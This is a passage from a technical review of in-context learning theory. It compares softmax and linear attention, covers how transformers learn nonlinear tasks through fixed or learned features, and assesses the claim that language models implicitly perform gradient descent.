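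In one version, the relevant token is always the one with the largest component along the identifying direction. A softmax head can solve this perfectly by making its scores very large. With L tokens, the best linear head that the authors analyse misses a share

1 − (1 + f(L)²)/L

of the signal, where f(L) is the average size of the largest of L standard Gaussian numbers. That comes to 66% with 10 tokens and 93% with 100. Linear weights grow only in proportion to the score, so a crowd of irrelevant tokens drowns out the winner.

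In another version, the relevant token is shifted along the identifying direction by an amount that depends on a signal strength ν. The linear head then misses

L(L − 1)/(L² + ν(L − 1))

which falls only like L/ν for strong signals. (The paper prints L/(L − 1) in place of L in this limit, but its exact formula gives L.) The softmax error falls exponentially in ν. Here softmax is the right function for a definite reason: given the sequence, the probability that each token is the relevant one is exactly a softmax of suitably scaled scores. The head computes those probabilities and uses them to average the values, which is the Bayes-optimal prediction.

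Duranthon and colleagues separate the effect of the exponential from that of normalisation. Suppose nothing identifies the relevant token, and sequences have one, two or three tokens with equal probability. The best strategy is then to average the tokens. Softmax divides by the actual length and has an error of 0.39, while a linear head has to use one divisor for all lengths and has an error of 0.50. A normalised attention function that grows more slowly than the exponential also handles varying lengths, but it falls further behind softmax as sequences get longer, so retrieval seems to need both normalisation and the exponential.

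With limited training data, the softmax head no longer reached the optimum, but it still beat the linear head in every setting tested, all of which used three tokens. These results are predictions from the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and they closely matched numerical training. The linear results assume that the key and value directions stay uncorrelated. Simulations support this assumption, but a full proof remains open.

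### Classification by similar examples

*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) replaces the numerical labels with classes. Each prompt has its own five class centres on a sphere, and every context point belongs to the class of the nearest centre. The centres are not given to the network. A linear layer can take one gradient step on the usual classification loss, starting from zero. Its score for a class is then the sum of xᵢ · xₙ₊₁ over the examples in that class, times a constant. A softmax layer can do the same with the dot product replaced by exp(−‖xᵢ − xₙ₊₁‖²/2s²), a measure of similarity with an adjustable width s. This is a step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent in the space of functions that such similarities generate.

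The softmax also divides by the sum of the similarities. Dragutinović and colleagues describe this as a learning rate that adapts to the context. But it also depends on the query, so no single gradient step with one rate would produce the layer's predictions for all queries. The layer can be described more plainly, and just as accurately, as taking a vote among the context labels that gives more weight to examples near the query. Because the first gradient step from zero is always a weighted sum of labels, the two descriptions are equivalent for a single layer.

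With 100 examples in 5 dimensions, trained layers closely matched these formulas in their predictions, their loss on individual prompts and their sensitivity to the query. Removing one feature at a time showed where the advantage over linear attention came from. With the best fixed width but no adaptive rate, accuracy was essentially that of the full softmax layer, though the loss was higher because the predictions were less confident. With an adaptive rate but a poorly chosen width, most of the gain disappeared. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the window width, as it does in regression on smooth functions.

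Some trained softmax layers instead attended most to the examples furthest from the query and lowered the probability of those examples' classes. These heads again have negative scores, but here they are not paired with heads that have positive scores.

### Do linear transformers train like full ones?

Linear transformers also serve as a model of how transformers train, quite apart from what they learn to compute. Ahn and colleagues, in the training paper, used three linear attention layers on regression in 5 dimensions and looked for features that earlier work had reported in full transformers trained on language. They found all of these:

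- Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, lowered the loss faster than stochastic gradient descent (SGD).
- The noise in the gradients had heavy tails, meaning that occasional batches gave very large errors.
- Adam's path went through regions where the curvature of the loss was less uneven. The measure of unevenness was 1.6 to 9.6 times as high for SGD as for Adam, compared with 1.4 to 3.5 times in the full transformers.
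- The loss curved less along the directions in which Adam moved.
- Curvature tended to increase with the size of the gradient, although this held only to a certain extent.

The small model lets researchers change one factor at a time. Heavier-tailed inputs produced heavier-tailed gradient noise. But Adam's relative advantage was about as large with light-tailed inputs, which suggests that heavy-tailed noise isn't the main reason for it. Increasing the number of layers from two to eight widened the gap between the optimisers.

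This evidence is useful for studying optimisers, because a three-layer linear model takes far less compute to train than a language model and is easier to analyse. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to explain the resemblance and that linear regression may not capture important features of language data.

The resemblance is no evidence of which algorithm a full transformer learns, because all five features describe the loss and its gradients during training, and networks that compute quite different functions can share them. For example, the earlier study that Ahn and colleagues compare against measured the link between curvature and gradient size in an LSTM. LSTMs have no attention, and the one that Fu and colleagues trained on in-context regression behaved quite differently from their transformer.

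## What happens when the task is nonlinear?

Linear attention learns only the linear part of a nonlinear task, however long the context. To learn the rest, the network needs nonlinear features of the inputs. Whether ridge regression still describes the network's behavior depends on whether those features stay fixed after pretraining or change with the prompt.

### The linear part of a nonlinear task

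Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, study single-index tasks, where the label depends on a single projection of the input:

y = f(z) + noise, with z = w* · x

The link function f is the same in every prompt, but w* changes. With standard Gaussian inputs and a w* of length 1, z is a standard Gaussian number.

They write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which do for Gaussian variables roughly what sines and cosines do for periodic functions. The first four are

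h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6

The product of two different hₘ averages to zero, and the square of each averages to one. So f = a₀h₀ + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …, where aₘ is the average of f(z)hₘ(z). The average of f² is the sum of the squared coefficients.

Linear attention recovers only a₁. Its prediction relies on the average of yᵢxᵢ over the context, where each input xᵢ is the sum of a component along w* and a remainder. The remainder is independent of the label, so their product averages to zero. The component along w* contributes the average of z f(z), which is a₁. A long context therefore gives the layer a₁w*, and the other coefficients only add scatter around it. The prediction is also linear in the query, so it can reproduce only the a₁z part of the query's label.

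Letey and colleagues turn this into an equivalence. In the high-dimensional limit that Lu and colleagues used for linear tasks, the layer's error on a nonlinear task with a₁ ≠ 0 equals its error on a linear task with weights a₁w* and label noise of variance

σ² + a₀² + a₂² + a₃² + …

The earlier formulas for context length, task diversity and pretraining prompts still apply with this larger noise. The derivation is partly heuristic, but it agrees with the paper's simulations.

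Take y = sin(z) without label noise. Integration by parts shows that the average of z sin(z) equals the average of cos(z), so

a₁ = e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61

The average of sin²(z) is (1 − e^(−2))/2 ≈ 0.432. The linear part accounts for a₁² ≈ 0.368 of this, so linear attention can capture 85% of the variance. The remaining 0.064 acts as noise, which makes the sine task effectively a slightly noisy linear task for this layer.

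The outcome is very different for y = z², which equals 1 + √2 h₂. Here a₁ is zero and the leftover is 1 + 2 = 3. An input and its mirror image have the same label, so their contributions to Xᵀy cancel. Longer contexts don't help, and neither do more varied tasks. Without regularisation, and with P > d² pretraining prompts, the error is

3P / (P − d²)

The layer pretrained on 2d² prompts has an error of 6, whereas always answering zero gives an error of 3. The layer has fitted its weights to noise, and even unlimited pretraining only reduces its error to 3.

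Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) prove in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* that adding layers of linear attention doesn't remove the limit. Vladymyrov and colleagues had shown that the prediction stays linear in the query at any depth, and the token format here also allows a constant term. No depth can therefore beat the best straight-line predictor, which for y = z² is the constant 1, with an error of 2.

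### Linear regression on nonlinear features

A task can be nonlinear in x and still be linear in some features of x. Suppose y = wx² in one dimension, and the context is (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Then Σxy is zero, so a linear fit through the origin has slope zero. If we replace each input with φ(x) = x², both examples become (1, 3), and least squares gives the correct w = 3.

In general, let the rows of a matrix Φ be the features φ(xᵢ). Ridge regression becomes

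ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy

and predicts ŵ · φ(xₙ₊₁). A single gradient step from zero predicts η Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ) · φ(xₙ₊₁). In a transformer, an MLP can compute φ for each token separately, and the attention layers after it can fit the linear model.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested this idea on sine waves, y = a sin(x + ρ), with a new amplitude a and phase ρ for each prompt and 10 noiseless examples. The task looks hard for a linear method, but two fixed features are enough, because

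a sin(x + ρ) = (a cos ρ) sin x + (a sin ρ) cos x

The network embedded each token in 40 dimensions, passed it through an MLP and applied one layer of linear attention. A control network had its attention weights fixed so that the layer took a gradient step, and only its embedding and MLP were trained. The two networks reached about the same loss. Their predictions were also similar before and after the attention step.

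This is weaker evidence than the same group's results for a single linear layer. The MLP takes the whole token as input, including the label, so a context example's features depend on y as well as x. The query's features come from a token with a zero in the label slot, so this is not strictly regression on φ(x). Both networks also started from the same initial embedding and MLP weights, which makes similar solutions more likely. Because the predictions are no longer linear in the query, comparing their derivatives checks the match only to first order.

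Sun and colleagues examine how many features each token must hold. They use a bilinear layer, a simple MLP variant that multiplies two linear projections of a token and can therefore compute products of inputs. A quadratic function of d inputs has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 terms, or 231 in 20 dimensions. A single block must fit all of them into each token. If it leaves some out, no context length can compensate for the missing terms.

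The computation can be split across several blocks. In the paper's construction, each block computes some of the products, takes a gradient step on the corresponding weights, and frees the space for the next block. Trained deep bilinear networks learned tasks with four inputs, even though these had 15 terms and the tokens had room for only 12, too few for a single block to handle the whole task. The networks improved with depth. Six layers of linear attention did much worse.

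In a second experiment, with cubic functions, networks did much worse when each MLP could read only the original inputs and not the products from earlier layers. So the trained networks build higher-order features out of lower-order ones, though this doesn't show that they follow the construction's schedule of gradient steps.

### Ridge regression on a fixed representation

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, looked inside trained transformers for these two stages. Their labels are

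y = w* · Φ(x) + noise

where Φ (here a function, not the matrix above) is an MLP with one to four layers and random weights. They drew Φ once and kept it for every prompt, while w* was a new Gaussian vector each time. The earlier Bayesian argument applies with Φ(x) in place of x, so the optimal predictor is ridge regression on Φ(x), with the same penalty as before. Pretraining is where the network has to learn Φ, because 40 noisy examples are far too few to work it out from the prompt.

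They first prove that a transformer can do this. In their construction, the lower layers compute Φ(xᵢ) at each input's token and copy it to the token holding the label. The upper layers then run gradient descent on the ridge objective. The number of upper layers grows with a condition number of about 1 + B²/λ, where B bounds the length of Φ(x). This condition number is about 100 in their main experimental setting, so the guarantee requires far more layers than the 12 in the networks they trained.

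Those networks had close to Bayes-optimal errors for every noise level, feature dimension and depth of Φ that Guo and colleagues tried. As with ordinary regression, that follows from a low pretraining loss and doesn't identify the computation. They got more evidence about the computation from linear probes, which have little power to compute Φ themselves. Φ(xᵢ) became easier to decode through the lower layers and harder through the upper ones, while the ridge prediction became steadily easier to decode. Deeper versions of Φ took more layers to appear. In one network trained with a four-layer Φ, the features appeared at the input's token in layer 5 and at the label's token in layer 6, and the prediction started to improve from layer 7.

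They then tested the upper layers separately. They removed the first four layers of a network trained with a three-layer Φ and gave the rest ordinary 20-dimensional linear regression problems, with no Φ. They also trained a small input layer to translate these problems into the format the upper layers normally receive from the lower ones. With a one-layer transformer as the translator, the upper layers solved the problems almost optimally. A one-layer transformer trained on the same problems by itself did no better than always answering zero, so the translator can't have been doing the regression. Purely linear translators also worked, though less well.

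I find this the most convincing result on nonlinear tasks because it comes from an intervention that could easily have given a negative result. It shows that pretraining on Φ left the network with a reusable linear learner in its upper layers, but not whether that learner is a ridge solver or some other near-optimal method. Full transformers have also failed on rescaled or unfamiliar inputs, which is a reason for caution.

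The same division of labour appeared in a task without separate labels. Each vector in a sequence was produced by computing fixed features of the last few vectors, applying a linear function that changed with every prompt, and adding noise. The trained network first copied the recent vectors into the current token and computed their features. It then copied over the previous token's features to pair them with the vector that followed. Its errors were again close to optimal.

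### Nonlinear attention as a source of features

A layer can also use nonlinear features without an MLP. The gradient step uses features only through the dot products φ(xᵢ) · φ(xₙ₊₁), and sometimes a simple formula, called a kernel, gives the dot product without computing φ. For example, if φ(x) lists all d² products of two coordinates of x, then φ(x) · φ(x′) = (x · x′)². A layer that squares its attention scores therefore takes a gradient step on quadratic features without wider tokens. On the examples (1, 3) and (−1, 3), with a step size of 0.5, it predicts 0.5(3x² + 3x²) = 3x², the right function.

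Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, extend this to any kernel K and any number of layers. Starting from f₀ = 0, layer l computes

fₗ₊₁(x) = fₗ(x) + ηₗ Σᵢ (yᵢ − fₗ(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ)

This is functional gradient descent, in which each step changes a whole function instead of a weight vector. The label slots hold the residuals yᵢ − fₗ(xᵢ), as they did in a stack of linear layers. When K is the ordinary dot product, the formula reduces to the original gradient-step construction.

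Suppose the labels come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at x and x′ have covariance K(x, x′). If the attention function matches K, the prediction approaches the Bayes-optimal one as the number of layers grows. In experiments, accuracy was highest when the attention function matched K. With label noise, the optimal predictor would be ridge regression on the kernel's features, even when there are infinitely many of them. So the model is still doing regression on fixed features, but the attention function determines which features it uses.

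Cheng and colleagues also ask whether training finds this solution. They show that it is a stationary point of the loss among networks that leave the inputs unchanged. They find another stationary point without that restriction, which alternates functional gradient steps with transformations of the inputs, much like GD++. They report that training consistently reached both. As with the earlier theorems for deep linear networks, a stationary point may not be the best solution.

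The stationary-point results also cover softmax and ReLU attention, but attention can be described as gradient descent only if its weights form a true kernel. Softmax weights don't, because a kernel must be symmetric in its two inputs and softmax divides by a sum that depends on the query.

### When fixed features waste examples

For y = z², ridge regression on products of the inputs eventually learns the right function, but it needs more examples than necessary. The label is a weighted sum of d(d + 1)/2 distinct products, which is 210 in 20 dimensions. Ridge regression estimates these 210 weights as if they were unrelated, whereas a Bayes-optimal predictor would use the fact that they all follow from the 20 entries of w*. The pretraining loss therefore favours ridge regression on features in the task of Guo and colleagues, where the feature weights are independent Gaussians, but not in a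 single-index task.

Pretraining can reduce the waste by narrowing the set of features. Kim and Suzuki (2024) analysed a model in which an MLP extracts features and passes them to linear attention. In *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) describe that work as focused on whether the optimisation converges. Their own theorem also addresses how many examples are needed.

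Oko and colleagues assume that every w* lies in the same r-dimensional subspace, with r much smaller than d. The link functions are polynomials of degree at most p and can change from task to task. The MLP learns features of that subspace during gradient-based pretraining, and the attention layer fits the link function on top of them. The number of examples needed in the context then grows as a power of r, with an exponent proportional to p, and doesn't depend on d. A method that uses only the prompt needs at least on the order of d examples, because it has to search all d dimensions for w*.

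The saving comes at the cost of more pretraining. The number of pretraining tasks grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to the information exponent, the index of the first nonzero Hermite coefficient. (The theorem assumes this is at least 2, so it covers link functions with no linear part, the case where linear attention learns nothing.)

They also trained a GPT-2-type network on cubic link functions with r = 8. Its error for a given number of examples was almost the same in 16 and 32 dimensions, and it needed fewer examples than kernel ridge regression or a neural network trained on the prompt. Part of this advantage comes from prior knowledge of the subspace, which the other two methods lacked.

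A different saving comes from estimating w* first and applying the nonlinearity afterwards. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compare the two orders. Their kernel learner computes fixed nonlinear features of each input and applies linear attention to them. Their feature learner applies linear attention to the raw inputs and passes the result through a learned function g:

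u = xₙ₊₁ᵀ W (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, prediction = g(u)

The number u is an estimate of z, up to scale. Because all tasks share a link function, pretraining can learn g once.

The kernel learner needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn the degree-k part of the link function, since there are about that many features of degree k. The feature learner needs only on the order of d examples to learn all the degrees, because a good estimate of z works for every degree. Gu and colleagues prove this for unlimited pretraining.

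Their test function has 75% of its variance in the linear part and 25% in the quadratic part. In high dimensions, with four noiseless examples per dimension, their formulas predict that the kernel learner misses 44% of the variance and the feature learner misses 30%. With 32 examples per dimension, the kernel learner misses 28% and the feature learner 5%. The kernel learner can't get below 25% until the context length approaches d², where d is the dimension.

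The feature learner uses linear attention to find w*, so the theory requires a₁ ≠ 0. For y = z², the estimate u would be pure noise. The function g is also fitted to the accuracy of u at the pretraining context length, so a very different test length can make the predictions worse, whereas the kernel learner always benefits from a longer test prompt.

With few pretraining tasks, the ranking depends on which tasks one tests. In 32 dimensions, with 24 listed tasks and 1,024 examples per prompt, the errors were:

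| Pretraining prompts | Listed tasks, kernel learner | Listed tasks, feature learner | New tasks, kernel learner | New tasks, feature learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.675 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.657 | 0.354 |

The kernel learner has 559 features and so 559² attention weights, compared with 32² for the feature learner. With enough prompts, the extra weights let it fit the listed tasks more closely. But 24 tasks cover only a small part of a 559-dimensional space, so it does badly on new ones. The formulas for finite pretraining come from the replica method, which is not rigorous, but they closely match these experiments.

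### Fixed or prompt-dependent features

Ridge regression can still explain the in-context step if pretraining fixes the features. The network then applies the same feature map φ to every prompt, and only the linear weights on φ(x) depend on the examples. If the labels in the prompt also change the features, no fixed φ makes the whole procedure ridge regression.

The two cases respond differently to changes in the labels. With fixed features and a fixed penalty, the prediction is linear in the context labels, as in ordinary ridge regression. So if two prompts share their inputs, adding their labels together must add their predictions. The feature learner breaks this rule whenever g is nonlinear, because g(u₁ + u₂) is not generally g(u₁) + g(u₂). One could run the same check on a trained transformer, provided the summed labels stay within the range it saw in pretraining and the noise level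 doesn't vary. (A network that adjusts its penalty to the noise would also break the rule.)

There is good evidence that trained transformers use fixed features, but it comes from tasks where fixed features are enough. The sine-wave tasks and the tasks with a fixed Φ are both linear in features that never change, so a network does not need to adapt its features to the prompt.

Guo and colleagues also tried a task between the two cases. Each prompt used one of several fixed representations, and the network had to infer which one from the examples. As with prompts of unknown noise, the optimal predictor is a weighted average of ridge predictions, here one for each representation. Because the labels affect the weights as well as the fits, this average is not a single ridge regression. The trained transformers came close to the optimum, but not as close as with one representation. In some settings,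 the probes suggested that the network made a prediction with each representation and then selected among them, a strategy that Bai, Chen and colleagues had earlier constructed by hand.

There is less evidence that transformers form new features from a prompt. The feature learner does so in a limited sense by estimating a new direction for each task, but its designers built that order of operations into the architecture. Gu and colleagues cite a capability result by Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), which shows that nonlinear transformers can learn features at inference time on single-index tasks. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* studies a more direct approach, training the model at test time.

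The method in that 2025 paper fine-tunes the MLP on the examples in each prompt, so the features adapt to the task even when the link function changes. For long enough prompts, its theorem gives an error that falls with the square root of the prompt length, apart from a term that depends on the network's width. But the weights change from prompt to prompt, so this is not in-context learning in the usual sense.

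For ordinary transformers with frozen weights, most of the evidence is behavioural. Garg and colleagues trained transformers that could learn small neural networks and decision trees from a prompt, tasks where the useful features differ between prompts. The GPT-2-type network of Oko and colleagues also did well when w* and the link function both varied. Neither result rules out a large set of fixed features, because such a set can approximate many functions, even if inefficiently. Counting the examples a network needs could help distinguish fixed features from features that adapt to the prompt. A general cubic function of 8 variables has 165 coefficients, while a cubic single-index function has 8 weights and a few link coefficients. If a network reliably learned cubic single-index functions from 40 examples, ridge regression on all the cubic features could not account for it.

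## Does this explain in-context learning in language models?

Present evidence suggests that these results mostly do not explain in-context learning in language models. The strongest version of the claim, that a language model given examples in a prompt is in effect fine-tuning itself, has done badly in tests on pretrained models. A more modest version, that the model fits a small regression to features it computes from the text, could still be true for some prompts and has hardly been tested.

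### Gradient descent on which weights?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that in-context learning is an implicit form of it. They start from an identity. Suppose gradient descent trains a linear layer with weights W₀ on inputs xᵢ. Each step adds an outer product eᵢxᵢᵀ to the weights, where eᵢ is the error signal at the layer's output, scaled by the step size. For a new input x, the trained layer then outputs

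W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ · x)

The sum is linear attention, with the error signals as values and the training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues start from attention and use the same identity to interpret it as a weight update. Once they drop the softmax, attention to the examples in a prompt adds Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) to the output, as would changing the weights by Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. They call the value vectors "meta-gradients" and conclude that GPT models are "meta-optimizers".

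Reversing the argument proves much less, because every linear attention layer has this form, even one with random weights. The sum is a gradient step only if the values are the error signals of some loss. This holds in von Oswald and colleagues' regression construction, where each value is an example's label minus the current prediction, up to sign. Dai and colleagues identify no such loss for the value vectors of a GPT model.

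The two papers also mean different things by gradient descent, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. In the regression work, the gradient is taken with respect to the 10 or 20 weights of a small linear model, which are not among the transformer's parameters. Dai and colleagues mean the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to its own key and value matrices. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and call the second claim the strong correspondence.

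### Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested their claim on six text classification datasets, using real language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They either put up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples. The fine-tuning took one step per example, in the same order as in the prompt, and changed only the key and value matrices.

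The accuracies already fit the claim poorly. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. Accuracy was higher with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by more than 10 points.

Dai and colleagues put more weight on measures of similarity. In the smaller model, the prompt corrected 86% of the test examples that fine-tuning corrected. But a method that is right 92.7% of the time on SST-2 will get most of those examples right anyway. They also compared the changes that the two procedures make to each attention layer's output. The cosine similarity averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, against about zero for random changes.

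Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in this last measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length one before subtracting the output without examples, and this scaling makes unrelated changes look similar. For example, if two unrelated random vectors, each √3 times as long as an output z, are added separately to z, the measure gives the two changes a similarity of 0.25. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

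They then ran the same comparison on a network with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. The table gives their scores for changes in attention outputs and for changes in attention weights, the latter using a corrected version of the measure.

| Measure and network | SST-2 | SST-5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
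| Attention outputs, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

On attention outputs, the untrained network scores at least as high as the trained one on every dataset except CB, so that similarity can't come from a learning algorithm the model acquired in pretraining. Running the same example texts through the same weights in both procedures may be enough to produce it. On attention weights, however, the trained network scores much higher on SST-5 and somewhat higher on Subj and SST-2. The paper's summary, that untrained models score at least as well, therefore holds only for attention outputs.

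Dai and colleagues offered further support with an experiment modelled on momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent. They added a decaying average of recent value vectors to the attention output, and average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the addition also makes attention favour recent tokens, and they note that earlier work had found such a bias helpful. The gain would therefore be unsurprising even if attention had nothing to do with gradient descent.

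### Gradients flow the wrong way

Another objection is structural. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on the error at the end of the network, which backpropagation carries back through the later layers. In a forward pass, however, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality.

Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer guesses the next word using the model's final output matrix, then updates its weights from the error in that guess alone. The similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights. Both similarities are still low. The new method also makes larger updates, and they could not rule this out as the cause of the increase.

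Layer causality is a strong argument against literal backpropagation inside a forward pass. The argument doesn't apply to the regression constructions, because their linear model is small enough that one layer can compute the model's error and the next can use it.

### Order, sparsity and outputs in LLaMA-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. One of their arguments is that gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, whereas a language model's answers depend on the order. They tested this on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, using ten orderings of eight examples. In-context learning was more sensitive to order than both gradient descent and two variants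 of it that process examples in sequence.

Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned on one example at a time, so order already mattered in Dai and colleagues' version. Shen and colleagues also apply the argument to implicit regression, but it fails there because language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose two examples have the same input, 1, and labels 1 and 3. Two layers each take a gradient step of size 0.5 on the summed loss, and the query is also 1. Without the mask, they predict 2 in either order. With it, the first example's residual can't reflect the second example, so the prediction is 2.75 if the label 1 comes first and 2.25 if the label 3 comes first. Stacked layers with a causal mask are therefore sensitive to order even if each implements the gradient-step construction exactly.

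Their second argument is that the known constructions need very sparse weights. In the one by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's actual matrices are far less sparse. This is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates of the token vectors fills in the zeros without changing what a linear attention layer computes, and nothing in pretraining favours the coordinates in which the weights are sparse.

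The third comparison is of outputs. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for 200 passes over one to eight examples, then compared its ten most likely next words with those of the original model given the same examples in its prompt. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. But most pairs of fine-tuned models, taken at different learning rates and stages of training, also had little overlap, so low overlap is not specific to comparisons with in-context learning.

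The accuracy results are more informative. After fine-tuning on 8 examples, the model scored 42% on AG News and 49% on SST-2. It took 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with only a few examples. If a prompt worked like fine-tuning, in-context learning should need about as many examples as fine-tuning does.

### What these tests leave open

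This evidence contradicts the strong claim. Fine-tuning and prompting with the same examples give different accuracies, and the internal similarities between them are either small or present without training.

In an implicit regression, early layers would turn each example's text into a vector of features and its label into another vector. Later attention layers would fit a linear map from the first to the second and apply it to the query. Guo and colleagues found roughly this division between layers in transformers trained on regression with a fixed nonlinear representation. A language model doing this would not need to change any parameter matrix the way fine-tuning does. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, where they expected a hidden linear model to be, and again found a gap. However, they trained that matrix on the language model's own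 loss rather than the squared error of a regression on internal features. They also acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible sub-model.

The modest claim remains tenable partly because it is flexible. After a single gradient step from zero, the prediction is a weighted sum of the example labels, so with enough freedom to choose the features, almost any such sum counts as regression. Transformers trained only on regression fail when the labels or inputs change scale, so a language model's version would probably work in an even narrower range of conditions.

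Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, planned a more direct test. They would give TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open language model, random linear tasks and compare its squared error with that of one gradient step and of GD++, the variant that also transforms the inputs. They describe the method but report no TinyLlama results. Their results for pretrained models come from gpt-4o-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model, which sorted points into two classes from coordinates written as text. Accuracy generally improved when the classes were further apart, as it would for almost any classifier. So we don't yet know from this work whether a language model's errors on linear tasks look like those of gradient descent.

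### Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

The idea that a prompt acts like a weight update came back in 2025 in a more careful form. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for a token without the context, and a + δ the output with it. Now remove the context and change W by

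ΔW = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), so the MLP receives exactly what it would with the context in place. In one dimension, suppose W is 4 and the context raises a from 2 to 3, so the product is 4 × 3 = 12. Leaving a at 2 and changing W to 6 gives the same result, 6 × 2 = 12.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn et al., 2025) extends the identity to the architectures of current open models and checks it on Gemma 3 and Falcon. One prompt was a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With patched weights and no prompt, the model produced the same words with nearly the same probabilities. The researchers had to compute new patches for every word, each time by running the original model on the full context.

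None of this is evidence that the model learns by gradient descent. The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. It holds even for the Mars prompt, which contains no examples to learn from. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the successive updates as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that one can rewrite any sequence of additions this way by choosing a suitable linear loss at each step. The identity becomes a least-squares gradient step only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, as in the regression construction.

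*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) reverses the question by trying to make gradient descent on a model behave more like prompting, which would have little point if the two already matched.

### Learning to predict the next token

Researchers train regression transformers specifically to learn in context. A language model instead learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, and its ability to use examples in its prompt is a by-product.

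The Bayesian argument for ridge regression doesn't apply to language models, because it relied on Gaussian task weights. The tasks in text are probably closer to a long list of recurring ones, such as translating or answering factual questions. In regression experiments, transformers pretrained on a short list of tasks learned to recognise those tasks instead of performing ridge regression.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, studied a case in between. They generated sequences of vectors by the rule

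sₜ₊₁ = W*sₜ + noise

with a new random matrix W* for each sequence, and trained transformers simply to predict the next vector. Nobody marks out examples and labels here. To predict well, the network has to form the pairs (s₁, s₂), (s₂, s₃) and so on for itself, estimate W* from them, and apply the estimate to the latest vector.

Trained seven-layer transformers did form the pairs. Their first attention layer attended almost entirely to the current and previous positions. After that layer, a linear probe could recover the previous vector from the current token, but little from further back. When a single linear attention layer was given the pairs as input and trained on next-token prediction, it learned to perform almost exactly one gradient step, this time from learned starting weights that need not be zero.

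The evidence for full transformers is less direct. At each context length, a three-layer network had almost the same error as three steps of a least-squares solver, and a seven-layer network almost the same as seven steps. The researchers had tuned the solver for accuracy, not to resemble the networks. As with ordinary regression, matching errors don't establish which algorithm the network uses. A second experiment, which gives more evidence about the mechanism, replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. In high enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss. A network that looked up the most similar earlier vector would need the softmax for that, so the result is evidence against the lookup explanation in this setting.

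They also gave a trained network ordinary regression prompts (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …), which it had not been given before. As examples were added, its error rose slightly and then fell. The error rose at first because the network pairs every vector with the next one, so it learns from false pairs such as (y₁, x₂) as well as true pairs such as (x₁, y₁). A prompt with n examples contains n − 1 false pairs. Training a single separator token to place between the examples improved the results considerably. Language models sometimes show the same early rise, though it could have other causes.

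These experiments show that a transformer can acquire a regression-like procedure without an explicit in-context learning objective, but not that training on text would have the same effect. Every sequence came from a new linear system, so predicting the next vector amounted to in-context regression. Von Oswald and colleagues say that their sequences are far from language, which is discrete and has a deep hierarchical structure. Their later MesaNet models, which have a built-in regression solver, did well on text, but this doesn't show that ordinary transformers already contain such a solver.

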